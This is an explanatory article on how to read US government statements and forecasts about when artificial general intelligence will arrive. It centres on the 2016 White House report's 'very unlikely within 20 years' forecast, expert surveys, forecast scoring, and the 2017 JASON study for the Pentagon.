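# US government statements and forecasts on when artificial general intelligence will arrive

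## What counts as an official forecast of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The White House used a similar definition in an October 2016 report. Since then, US officials, agencies, commissions and members of Congress have made many public statements that bear on when AGI will arrive. A report that several departments reviewed before publication carries more weight than a remark on a podcast, because it commits the government and not just the speaker.

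Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A timeline is a claim about when AGI will arrive, expressed as a date, a range of years or the probability that it will arrive by a certain date.

### The event and the date

A checkable forecast needs a date, a likelihood, and an event clear enough for people to agree whether it happened. For AGI, the event is the hardest of the three to define.

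Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed, and measure them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score does not directly predict how much work machines will take over, so a psychologist and a labour economist could both write "AGI by 2030" and mean different events. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions as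 too closely tied to humans, whose own abilities are not general either.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against six families of definition. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the sixth view holds that the question has no yes-or-no answer. The finding that definitions give different answers is more secure than the individual results. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so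 those results might change with a different scorer or newer models.

Forecast dates also depend on the definition. In an expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The experts gave the full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though most people outside the field would take them to describe the same event.

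### Turning words into odds

Officials usually express likelihood in words, and readers often interpret those words differently from the people who wrote them. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by Sherman Kent, describes a US intelligence estimate of March 1951 that called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, what odds the board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members and found that, although they had agreed on the wording, the odds they had in mind ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

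Kent's remedy was to tie a few expressions to ranges of odds and keep "possible" for a separate use. He pointed out that it is possible for any horse in a race to win, even one with three legs. He grouped "could", "may" and "might" with "possible". A writer who uses these words properly tells the reader that an event is neither certain nor impossible, that the writer can't give odds, and that some contingency planning may be needed.

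Kent never got his colleagues to adopt a fixed vocabulary, and a binding rule came only decades later. After the September 11 attacks and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress required reviews of how analysts express uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007, according to a history from the National Intelligence University. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current version of the directive, has since been amended by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires analysts who state a likelihood to use one of two matching sets of terms.

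| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a judgement that AGI is "very unlikely" before 2030 would still allow a chance of up to one in five, which is significant for an event this consequential. The scale does not include the word "could".

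Under the directive, judgements should also address the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome, all of which a checkable AGI forecast needs. If analysts give a confidence level, meaning how far they trust the basis for a judgement, they must put it in a separate sentence from the likelihood, since an agency can have low confidence in its view that something is very likely. They must also explain the change when a major judgement differs from earlier published analysis.

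These rules bind only the intelligence community, which comprises the CIA, the National Security Agency, the other bodies that fall under the National Security Act's definition, and any that the president or the intelligence director adds. When a White House office or the Commerce Department writes "likely", the word has no defined percentage range. Even within the intelligence community, a practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the framework. The ranges are therefore a fair reading of an intelligence product that adopts the scale, but only a rough guide to one that does not.

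### Who can speak for the government

The president can personally commit the executive branch to a position, whether in a State of the Union address or in a remark to reporters that may not have been reviewed. White House offices and cabinet departments publish reports and send officials to testify. A useful test for these statements is whether the text went through clearance, the process in which other parts of the government review a document before its release.

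Clearance is most formal when legislation is involved, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, runs that process. OMB's *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* (2025), a memorandum to the heads of departments, lays out the steps. An agency submits its draft bill, letter or testimony, and OMB circulates it to affected agencies and other White House offices. They may accept the draft, ask for changes or, if it is a bill, propose a complete substitute. Staff settle most disputes through discussion. OMB then tells the agency that it may send the document to Congress or, if a bill conflicts with the administration's aims, that it may not. The process is meant to ensure that the administration "speaks with one voice". An official's testimony on a pending AI bill therefore goes through a review that the official's interviews do not. Reports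 to Congress also need this clearance if they contain views on legislation. Many other reports and speeches do not need it, so readers have to look for other signs of review, such as a list of the departments that took part.

"Cleared" can also mean that the Department of Defense (DoD) allows a paper to be published without endorsing its views. *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (DoD 2019) sets out how the department reviews material before publication. Reviewers check for secrets and for consistency with policy, but students and faculty at military schools get more latitude. The department will clear their work even if the author "takes issue" with official policy, provided the author describes that policy accurately and the text does not harm the department's interests. A war college paper predicting AGI by 2028 could therefore be cleared without being an official DoD forecast.

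Congress is a separate branch and speaks as a body through the laws and resolutions it passes, so a senator who gives a date for AGI speaks as an individual. Independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, which Congress set up to work at some distance from the White House, are responsible for their own assessments, and one agency's projection does not bind another.

Advisory panels look more official than they are. Marchsteiner notes in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview, that they go by many names, including commissions, task forces, councils and boards, and mostly exist to exchange ideas and make recommendations. The act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024), makes their function "advisory only". Another clause, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5*, leaves the "policy to be expressed" on a panel's subject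 solely to the president or a federal officer, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the president or a delegate has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about the recommendations, or why it will do nothing, and that reply is where to look for the government's own view. A group made up wholly of federal officials is not an advisory committee under the act, so readers can't tell whether the act covers a "committee" named on a title page without knowing who its members were.

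Contractors' reports raise a similar problem. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) distinguish an agency's views from "someone's opinion". If an agency releases an outsider's work in a way that suggests it agrees, the work must meet the quality standards for the agency's own information. Funding alone does not make those standards apply, because the agency has not sponsored the release if the researcher decides whether and what to publish.

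Officials may also speak for themselves. Under the ethics rule on *Teaching, speaking, and writing* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an official who lectures or writes in a private capacity may mention the government post as one of several biographical details, or use it with an article in a scientific or professional journal if the article carries a disclaimer. The Department of Justice's *Disclaimer For Outside Writing* (2023) is a one-sentence model stating that the views do not necessarily represent those of the agency or the United States. Interviews given in office are harder to classify. The official appears under the full title, usually with no disclaimer, and the audience cannot tell how much of the answer others in the agency would endorse.

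### Five questions and six kinds of statement

Five questions sort most of the record.

1. Who issued the statement?
2. Who cleared it, and did they review the substance or only check that it was safe to release?
3. What event does it name, and under whose definition?
4. What date or probability does it give? A flat "will" or "will not" counts here, though it is a crude way to state odds.
5. What policy follows from it?

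A government plan for AGI is weak evidence that the planners expect it soon, because governments also spend money preparing for things they think improbable. But an agency or official that gives a confident date without changing any budget, rule or deadline has committed very little to that forecast.

| Kind of statement | How to recognise it | What it commits the government to |
|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | A government body issues a view on when AGI will arrive as its own assessment, after clearance | That view, until the body revises it |
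| Outside advice | A panel, commission or contractor writes it for the government | Nothing, unless an official with authority adopts it |
| Personal forecast | A present or former official voices an expectation that no government body has adopted | Nothing |
| Contingency planning | A body prepares for AGI because it might come, without saying how likely it is or when | The preparations |
| Scenario | Writers describe a possible future to explore its consequences | Nothing about what they expect |
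| Naming | A body puts a label on a technology | The label |

Scenarios in intelligence reports are especially easy to mistake for forecasts, because ODNI requires analysts to consider alternatives, above all when an unlikely event would have large effects. A report may therefore describe AGI in detail because analysts thought it improbable. The executive branch's use of the term "Super Intelligence" also implies no date for AGI. As MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* explains, the term has referred to the same technologies that the law calls artificial intelligence since the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

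One document can contain several kinds of statement. A cleared report might quote a survey of researchers, outline a scenario and include an order for a department to prepare, without giving the government's own forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### One sentence from three speakers

Take an invented sentence: "AGI could arrive this decade."

Suppose the sentence "AGI could arrive this decade" appears in a report from a White House office after a dozen departments have reviewed the text. The issuer and the clearance are about as strong as they can be. The event is clear only if the report defines AGI. "This decade" is nearly a date, although people may disagree about whether the decade ends with 2029 or 2030. But "could" gives no probability, so someone who put the chance at 2 per cent could accept the sentence as readily as someone who put it at 70 per cent. If the next paragraph orders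 the departments to prepare, the passage is contingency planning. A headline that the White House expects AGI by 2030 would be wrong.

An advisory commission's final report to the president is outside advice, however it is worded. If the commissioners wrote that AGI would probably arrive by 2030, that would be the commission's forecast. It would become the government's only if the president or a federal officer adopted it.

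A deputy national security adviser might predict in an interview when AGI will arrive, without having the answer cleared or being asked what AGI means. That prediction is a personal view, though it deserves attention because the adviser may have read secret assessments and spoken with the heads of the AI companies. A prediction made a year after the adviser left office would also be personal, even though headlines tend to keep the job title.

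To issue a forecast that others could check, the White House office would have to write something more like "An AI system that can do any desk job as well as a typical worker in that job will probably exist by the end of 2030." If an intelligence agency wrote that sentence under Directive 203, "probably" would mean a chance of 55 to 80 per cent, but from the White House it would mean only more likely than not, with no defined range.

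## The White House forecast of 2016

On 12 October 2016, about three months before Barack Obama left office, the White House published a forecast of when AGI would arrive. The forecast appeared in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. The report covered what AI could do, how agencies might use it and how the government should regulate it.

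The forecast has two versions. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the US chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to show broadly applicable intelligence equal to or above that of humans in the next 20 years, a period that ends in October 2036. According to the main text, private-sector experts agreed that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades", and the council's Committee on Technology concurred. The second version gives no probability or firm date, although "decades" must mean at least two.

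The report defined General AI, also called AGI, as a future system whose "apparently intelligent behavior" is at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. The word "apparently" makes behaviour the test, whether or not the machine really understands anything. Because the definition covers the full range of tasks, GPT-5's score of zero for storing new long-term memories would be enough to disqualify it. In their letter, Holdren and Smith wrote of "broadly applicable" intelligence rather than General AI, and that could arguably arrive while a few human abilities were still missing. A system might therefore prove their forecast wrong before it met the definition in the main text.

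### Who stood behind it

A Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, set up in May 2016, developed the report. Ed Felten of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology chaired the subcommittee. Its members included twenty departments and agencies, such as the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency, and seven offices within the Executive Office of the President. The Committee on Technology then reviewed the report and, according to the letter, "concurred with its contents".

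The statement is an official forecast because its substance was reviewed in this way. It is not an intelligence estimate, although the intelligence agencies had seats on the subcommittee, so the agencies' range of 5 to 20 per cent for "very unlikely" is only a rough guide to what Holdren and Smith meant.

The committee also relied on outsiders, concurring with a consensus that it attributed to private-sector experts. Some of the evidence for that consensus came from public comments, which OSTP requested in June 2016 and which drew 161 responses. *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, includes extracts from some of them. Stephen Smith, responding for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about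 the prospects of superintelligence. Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, wrote that most experts thought it was decades away and might never come. Neither extract includes a count of the people who held these views.

### The case for "at least decades"

The report argued that AI had made remarkable progress on single tasks such as image recognition, translation and games, which it called Narrow AI, but that decades of attempts to reach General AI by extending those systems had made little headway. Each application seemed to need its own methods, so engineers could not extend one narrow solution into general intelligence. Leading researchers also told officials at workshops that they saw no clear path to General AI.

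A footnote cited overly optimistic AI forecasts from the past as a warning. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Early hopes for machine translation were also premature. The same footnote gave a range of expert opinion on when AGI would arrive, from 2030 to centuries away. The earliest date was only 14 years away, well within the letter's 20-year window, so at least some experts disagreed with the consensus that the committee endorsed.

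The council also cited two studies of past forecasts and summarized both inaccurately. One, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), reviewed 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 that gave a date for human-level AI. The council wrote that most of them put General AI "in the next 20 years". The paper found that over a third, not most, gave a date between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts did no better than non-experts. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27.

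Armstrong and colleagues offer an explanation for the poor record. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, and people who forecast AGI have neither advantage. The kind of work that remains also matters. Managers can often estimate how long a job will take if it needs only effort and money, but nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that mathematicians had studied for more than a century without solving, which left no clear way to predict the date of a proof.

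The other study was a 2012 review of technology forecasts that Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, prepared for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to the council's footnote, it found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead "were rarely better than coin-flips". New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the results more favourably. Mullins's team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Forecasts were generally more accurate than uninformed guesses, though longer-range ones did worse, and six of the eight forecasting methods beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a journal article from the same project,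 tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy.

A later study by Mullins, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), examined forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. It counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could miss by six years and still count. Between 33 and 36 per cent succeeded, whether they looked ten years ahead or more than twenty. Mullins concluded that forecasts at every horizon beat an uninformed guess, since a year picked at random would usually fall outside the window. Forecasts based on expert opinion, the method most people use to forecast AGI, succeeded only 16 per cent of the time, in a sample of 61 from a single document.

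Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he is not convinced by the random-guess models used for comparison in either of Mullins's studies. He also thinks it is hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts, because so many were vague or gave no probabilities.

The poor record of dated predictions was a good reason to distrust any forecast that AGI would arrive in a particular year. It was weaker evidence about the council's own forecast, that AGI would not arrive within 20 years. That forecast would be correct if AGI arrived in 2037, in 2200 or never, so it was much easier to get right than a date. The council used the record mainly to warn against optimism, but Armstrong and his co-authors had called for more uncertainty in every type of AI prediction, and wider uncertainty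 makes an early arrival more likely as well as a late one.

### The survey of experts

The council described a survey by two Oxford philosophers as an example of how to track expert opinion. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, rather than AGI, because they thought that term would tie the survey to one camp. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of it existing, assuming no major disruption to scientific progress.

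| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
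| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The council reported that half the respondents thought human-level General AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. This matches the overall median, although the council replaced the term "high-level machine intelligence" with "General AI".

The council also stated that 80 per cent of respondents believed General AI would eventually be achieved, but Müller and Bostrom did not ask that question. Two of their results give a similar figure. When asked which research approaches might contribute most, 17.8 per cent of respondents chose the answer that no method ever would, and 16.5 per cent ticked "never" for the year when the chance would reach 90 per cent. Subtracting either figure from 100 leaves a little over 80. But a person who will never be 90 per cent sure of something may still expect it to happen. Only 4.1 per cent ticked "never" for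 a 50 per cent chance, so belief in eventual success may have been more common than the council reported.

The council also wrote that most respondents believed General AI would eventually surpass humans. They had estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years, assuming that high-level machine intelligence already existed. The median estimate was 75 per cent overall but 50 per cent among the most-cited authors.

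The overall figures depend heavily on who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while the largest group, with 72, had attended a conference on AGI. Attendees probably think AGI more achievable than most researchers do, and they were also the keenest to respond. The other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050 for even odds. Some critics refused to take part, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing sceptic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing experts expected a later date, but three answers are far too few to settle the matter.

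### "Very unlikely" by 2036, even odds by 2040

A median of 50 per cent by 2040 is hard to reconcile with a letter that calls the event "very unlikely" by October 2036. Experts who gave even odds by 2040 would hardly have placed nearly all of that chance in the last four years or so.

The median respondent put the chance at 10 per cent by 2022 and 50 per cent by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 41 per cent by 2036. For the most-cited authors, whose median dates for the same probabilities were 2024 and 2050, it gives about 28 per cent. These are rough estimates that nobody in the survey gave, and real opinions need not follow a straight line. On the intelligence community's scale, "very unlikely" ends at 20 per cent, so analysts using it would have called either figure "unlikely".

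The definitions account for some of the difference, though it is not clear how much. Doing most professions is easier than matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks, so the survey's event could come first. But many professions involve physical work, which a purely cognitive test leaves out, so a machine might pass the council's test and still be unable to do jobs such as plumbing.

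Holdren and Smith may also have discounted the experts' dates because earlier experts had been too optimistic. The council called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" just after describing the long history of excessive optimism. Such an adjustment would be reasonable, but neither the letter nor the main text gives its size, so readers cannot tell how the council got from one set of odds to the other.

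Another survey from the same year is more consistent with the letter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2058, and that a new group surveyed in 2019 gave the same chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The 2016 results came out too late for the council to use, but they suggest that "at least decades" was a fair summary of mainstream opinion at the time. "Very unlikely" within 20 years was a stronger claim, and the survey the council cited did not support it.

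### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is a standard way to grade a forecast of this kind. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1.

Suppose "very unlikely" means 10 per cent. The letter's forecast would then score (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, if AGI arrives by October 2036, and (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01, if it does not. A forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way.

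| Probability of AGI by October 2036 | Score if it arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the low end of "very unlikely" on the intelligence scale) | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (the high end) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 41% (the straight-line estimate for all survey respondents) | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The letter's forecast therefore scores very well if AGI does not arrive by the deadline and very badly if it does. Its expected score depends on the true chance of AGI by the deadline, *q*. A 10 per cent forecast has an expected score of 0.81*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*) = 0.01 + 0.8*q*, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.25 of a 50 per cent forecast when *q* is below 0.3. So if the true chance in 2016 was under 30 per cent, "very unlikely" was the better forecast, even if AGI arrives in 2035.

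Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by honestly announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* and announces *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

The main text is harder to score because the committee probably did not mean its forecast to be absolute. Taken literally, "will not be achieved for at least decades" gives AGI a zero probability of arriving within two decades, which would score 0 if AGI does not arrive in that time and the maximum of 1 if it does.

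Someone would also have to judge whether AGI had arrived. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would count. The council's definition is better, but two careful judges could still disagree about a system that matched people at almost every cognitive task. Even if they agreed, a single score would be weak evidence about the council's judgement, because events with a 10 per cent chance still happen one time in ten, and it takes many forecasts to tell whether a forecaster is poor or just unlucky.

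### Why the forecast was to have little effect on policy

The National Science and Technology Council said that AGI was far off. It also argued that fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", whether or not they were justified.

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. Machines might improve themselves so quickly that they race far ahead of people, but this is far from certain. They might equally go on improving gradually after they pass human intelligence.
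3. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether the fears are justified or not.
4. The best way to prepare for speculative risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already causes, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The council concluded that prudence called for "some attention" to harmful superintelligence but that it should not be the main driver of AI policy.

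The council's argument depends on its forecast more than its wording suggests. The argument relies mainly on the claim that the right policies are the same either way, which would mean that officials do not need to know when AGI will come. That claim is much more plausible if AGI is decades away. If AGI were five years away, the government would need rules for it in the near term, and work on privacy and present-day safety would be unlikely to cover everything.

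In 2016, MIRI, which had worried about superintelligence for years, called the report "very promising" and singled out its recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, had told OSTP that machine-learning researchers were used to building something and seeing what happened, and that nobody should approach the final development of superintelligent machines that way. He wanted work on the theory to begin well before such machines existed. Someone with that view could accept a distant date for AGI and still want the research funded immediately, so the council's fourth step gave MIRI much of what it was asking for.

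The computer scientist Alan Bundy agreed with the council. In his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) wrote that its report "wisely ignores" concerns about the Singularity, his term for machines overtaking and supplanting humans. He saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards AGI would improve in the foreseeable future, and he accepted that the immediate actions should be the same in any case. He was more worried that AI might disrupt work faster than society could adjust, perhaps with a period of mass unemployment, and he thought the council had not brought this out.

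The council had noted that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Bill Hibbard, author of the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002), disagreed. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that because minds have a physical basis, technology will inevitably produce better ones, and AI will eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. He suspected that OSTP knew its comparison was too modest and used it to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence for this.

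Hibbard gave no date for any of this, so he was not disputing the 20-year forecast. The more serious challenge is his proposal that the public have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and that the government try to detect powerful systems around the world, much as it looks for nuclear weapons. Few people would propose such measures for a technology on the scale of the mobile phone. If he was right about the stakes, the best policies for 2016 were not the same either way, so the council's third step fails even if AGI is a long way off.

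Obama took a position close to the council's. In a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes, he said that "we're still a reasonably long way away" from general AI and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He spoke of "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", and added "if ever". This was a loose answer that plainly referred to other people's estimates. Three decades from 2016 would be 2046, ten years after the letter's window closes. He also saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon", so that a later generation could see it coming and work out what to do.

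### Milestones and monitoring

At the 2016 workshops, officials asked researchers how the government would know that General AI was getting close. The National Science and Technology Council grouped the answers into three types, and AI has since made very uneven progress on the council's examples.

Some researchers expected General AI to emerge as narrow systems gradually took on broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot doing all routine housecleaning as well as a person. AI agents can now do a much wider range of computer work, and as of late 2026 they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress does not settle whether a machine could pass the housecleaning test, which also requires handling unfamiliar objects in a cluttered room.

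Others expected separate AI methods to merge, and considered it a milestone for one method to cover applications that had previously needed several. In 2016 the council wrote that this kind of generalisation was infeasible because each application seemed to need a different method. AI has since reached the milestone: developers now use the same basic approach, training a very large neural network on huge amounts of data, for translation, programming, image recognition and mathematics, and a single model can often do all four.

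A third group thought progress would come from solving specific technical problems. They most often named transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. The council imagined a model trained to translate English into Spanish that could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Today's chatbots do all three, usually without further training, so AI has met this milestone too.

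The researchers offered these milestones as signs that General AI "may be approaching", so meeting two of the three does not prove that it has arrived. But this progress weakens the council's technical argument, which relied heavily on a "broad chasm" between narrow and general systems. A White House office would need a different reason to repeat the forecast today.

Three of the council's recommendations were about monitoring AI progress. The council recommended that the subcommittee monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and revise the list of milestones as expert opinion changed (Recommendation 10). It also recommended that the government follow progress in other countries (Recommendation 11) and that companies keep the government informed about their own progress, including how likely they were to reach milestones soon (Recommendation 12). The council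 also suggested repeating expert surveys often enough to detect changes of opinion, and running prediction markets, in which people bet money on their predictions.

Pairing the forecast with contingency planning was sensible, because the forecast might be wrong. But the three recommendations set no deadlines, and the subcommittee only had to "consider" reporting to the public, so it could have followed Recommendation 10 without publishing anything. Recommendation 12 relied on companies to cooperate. Most basic research was still published openly in 2016, but the council warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial labs more secretive. By late 2026 the leading labs had models stronger than any they had released, so an official who watched only the public models would have missed the most capable ones.

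## Advice from outside panels and commissions, 2017 to 2024

In the eight years after the White House's 2016 forecast, four groups that could not speak for the government wrote reports for it that discussed AGI. JASON, a body of independent scientists who advise the Pentagon, produced *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issued its *Final Report* in March 2021. Gladstone AI, a small company, gave the State Department an action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall 2024). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a race to AGI at the top of its *2024 Report to Congress*.

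| Report | Who asked for it | Who wrote it | Duty to reply under the advisory-committee law |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, January 2017 | The Pentagon's research and engineering office | Independent scientists working through MITRE, a nonprofit contractor | None |
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Congress, in a 2018 defence law | Commissioners whom members of Congress and two cabinet secretaries chose | Arguably, because it advised the president |
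| Gladstone AI, February 2024 | The State Department | Three authors, under contract | None |
| Review Commission, November 2024 | Congress, in a standing mandate that dates from 2000 | Twelve commissioners | None |

All four are outside advice, so any forecast in them commits only its authors.

### JASON finds no revolution in AGI

The Pentagon office that sponsored the JASON study wanted AGI because, according to its statement of work, existing robots did well in narrow, structured settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones that matter to the military. The office argued that the remedy was to develop a science of general machine intelligence, and it asked JASON four questions about how far that science had come.

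When asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs that machines would need to acquire and organise knowledge in a general way, JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." It found that machines could reason and plan in some large, uncertain domains, such as city streets for self-driving cars, but did not credit this to any element of general intelligence. It concluded that scientists did not understand social cognition well enough to design machines that people would trust, although it saw considerable potential in systems that represent a user's goals. JASON also said the methods for verifying that AI agents would do what people wanted were immature.

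It concluded that, in the midst of a revolution in AI, there were "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI".

JASON based this mainly on the sources of recent progress. Since about 2010, fast graphics chips and huge sets of labelled examples had allowed engineers to train neural networks with many layers, a method known as deep learning. Between 2011 and 2015, the error rate for computer captioning of images fell from 25 per cent to about 3 per cent, compared with roughly 5 per cent for people. But most of these successes depended on large labelled data sets for each task, so JASON saw the field as advancing one domain at a time.

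JASON also doubted that famous milestones showed progress toward AGI. In 1997, shortly after a computer beat the world chess champion, a *New York Times* article suggested that a machine victory over a human champion at Go would be a sign of AI becoming as good as the real thing. Google's AlphaGo won such a match in 2016. JASON attributed the win to neural networks combined with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and a massive search through possible moves, not to a breakthrough in general cognition. Passing a supposed test of general intelligence was poor evidence that AGI was near if special-purpose methods could keep doing it.

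JASON used two descriptions of AGI. One was a machine that can successfully perform any task a human might do, and the other stressed the ability to set independent goals. A system that did every office job on request but never set its own goals would nearly meet the first description but fail the second.

None of these statements gives a date. "No present signs" describes the field as JASON saw it in 2016 and early 2017, and doesn't rule out a revolution soon afterward. JASON came closest to a forecast when it quoted the AI100 study panel, a group of prominent AI researchers who thought machines with self-sustaining long-term goals were unlikely "in the near future". The panel was looking ahead to 2030 but gave no probability.

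JASON described the AI of 2017 accurately, but its reasoning about AGI was a weak guide to the following decade. It printed a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player and said that no machine could discuss whether another person in the picture would put money in the player's tip bag. It added that a large enough data set of human activity might allow deep learning to do this plausibly. Chatbots can now discuss such a picture, largely because of more data, more computing power and bigger networks, which JASON had thought might affect AGI "only modestly".

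The Federation of American Scientists, which first reported the study, went further than JASON had. Its summary described sentient machines as "somewhere far over the horizon" and said they might always remain fictional. Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, was equally sweeping, but the article treated the study as advice. When Motherboard asked the Defense Department how it used such work, a spokesperson replied that JASON's insights "complement DoD's internal assessments" and that officials consider them when choosing research investments. Steven Aftergood of the Federation told Motherboard that the studies were "purely advisory", though often influential.

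Motherboard's main reservation was that JASON, as it had itself disclosed, saw only unclassified research, most of it from universities. This limitation matters less than it might seem, because companies and universities were doing the work JASON described as revolutionary, and much of that work was public.

JASON advised the department to keep its spending on AGI "modest" and to put more into AI that helps people do their jobs. A department spokesperson did not commit it to either recommendation.

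### The National Security Commission declines to forecast

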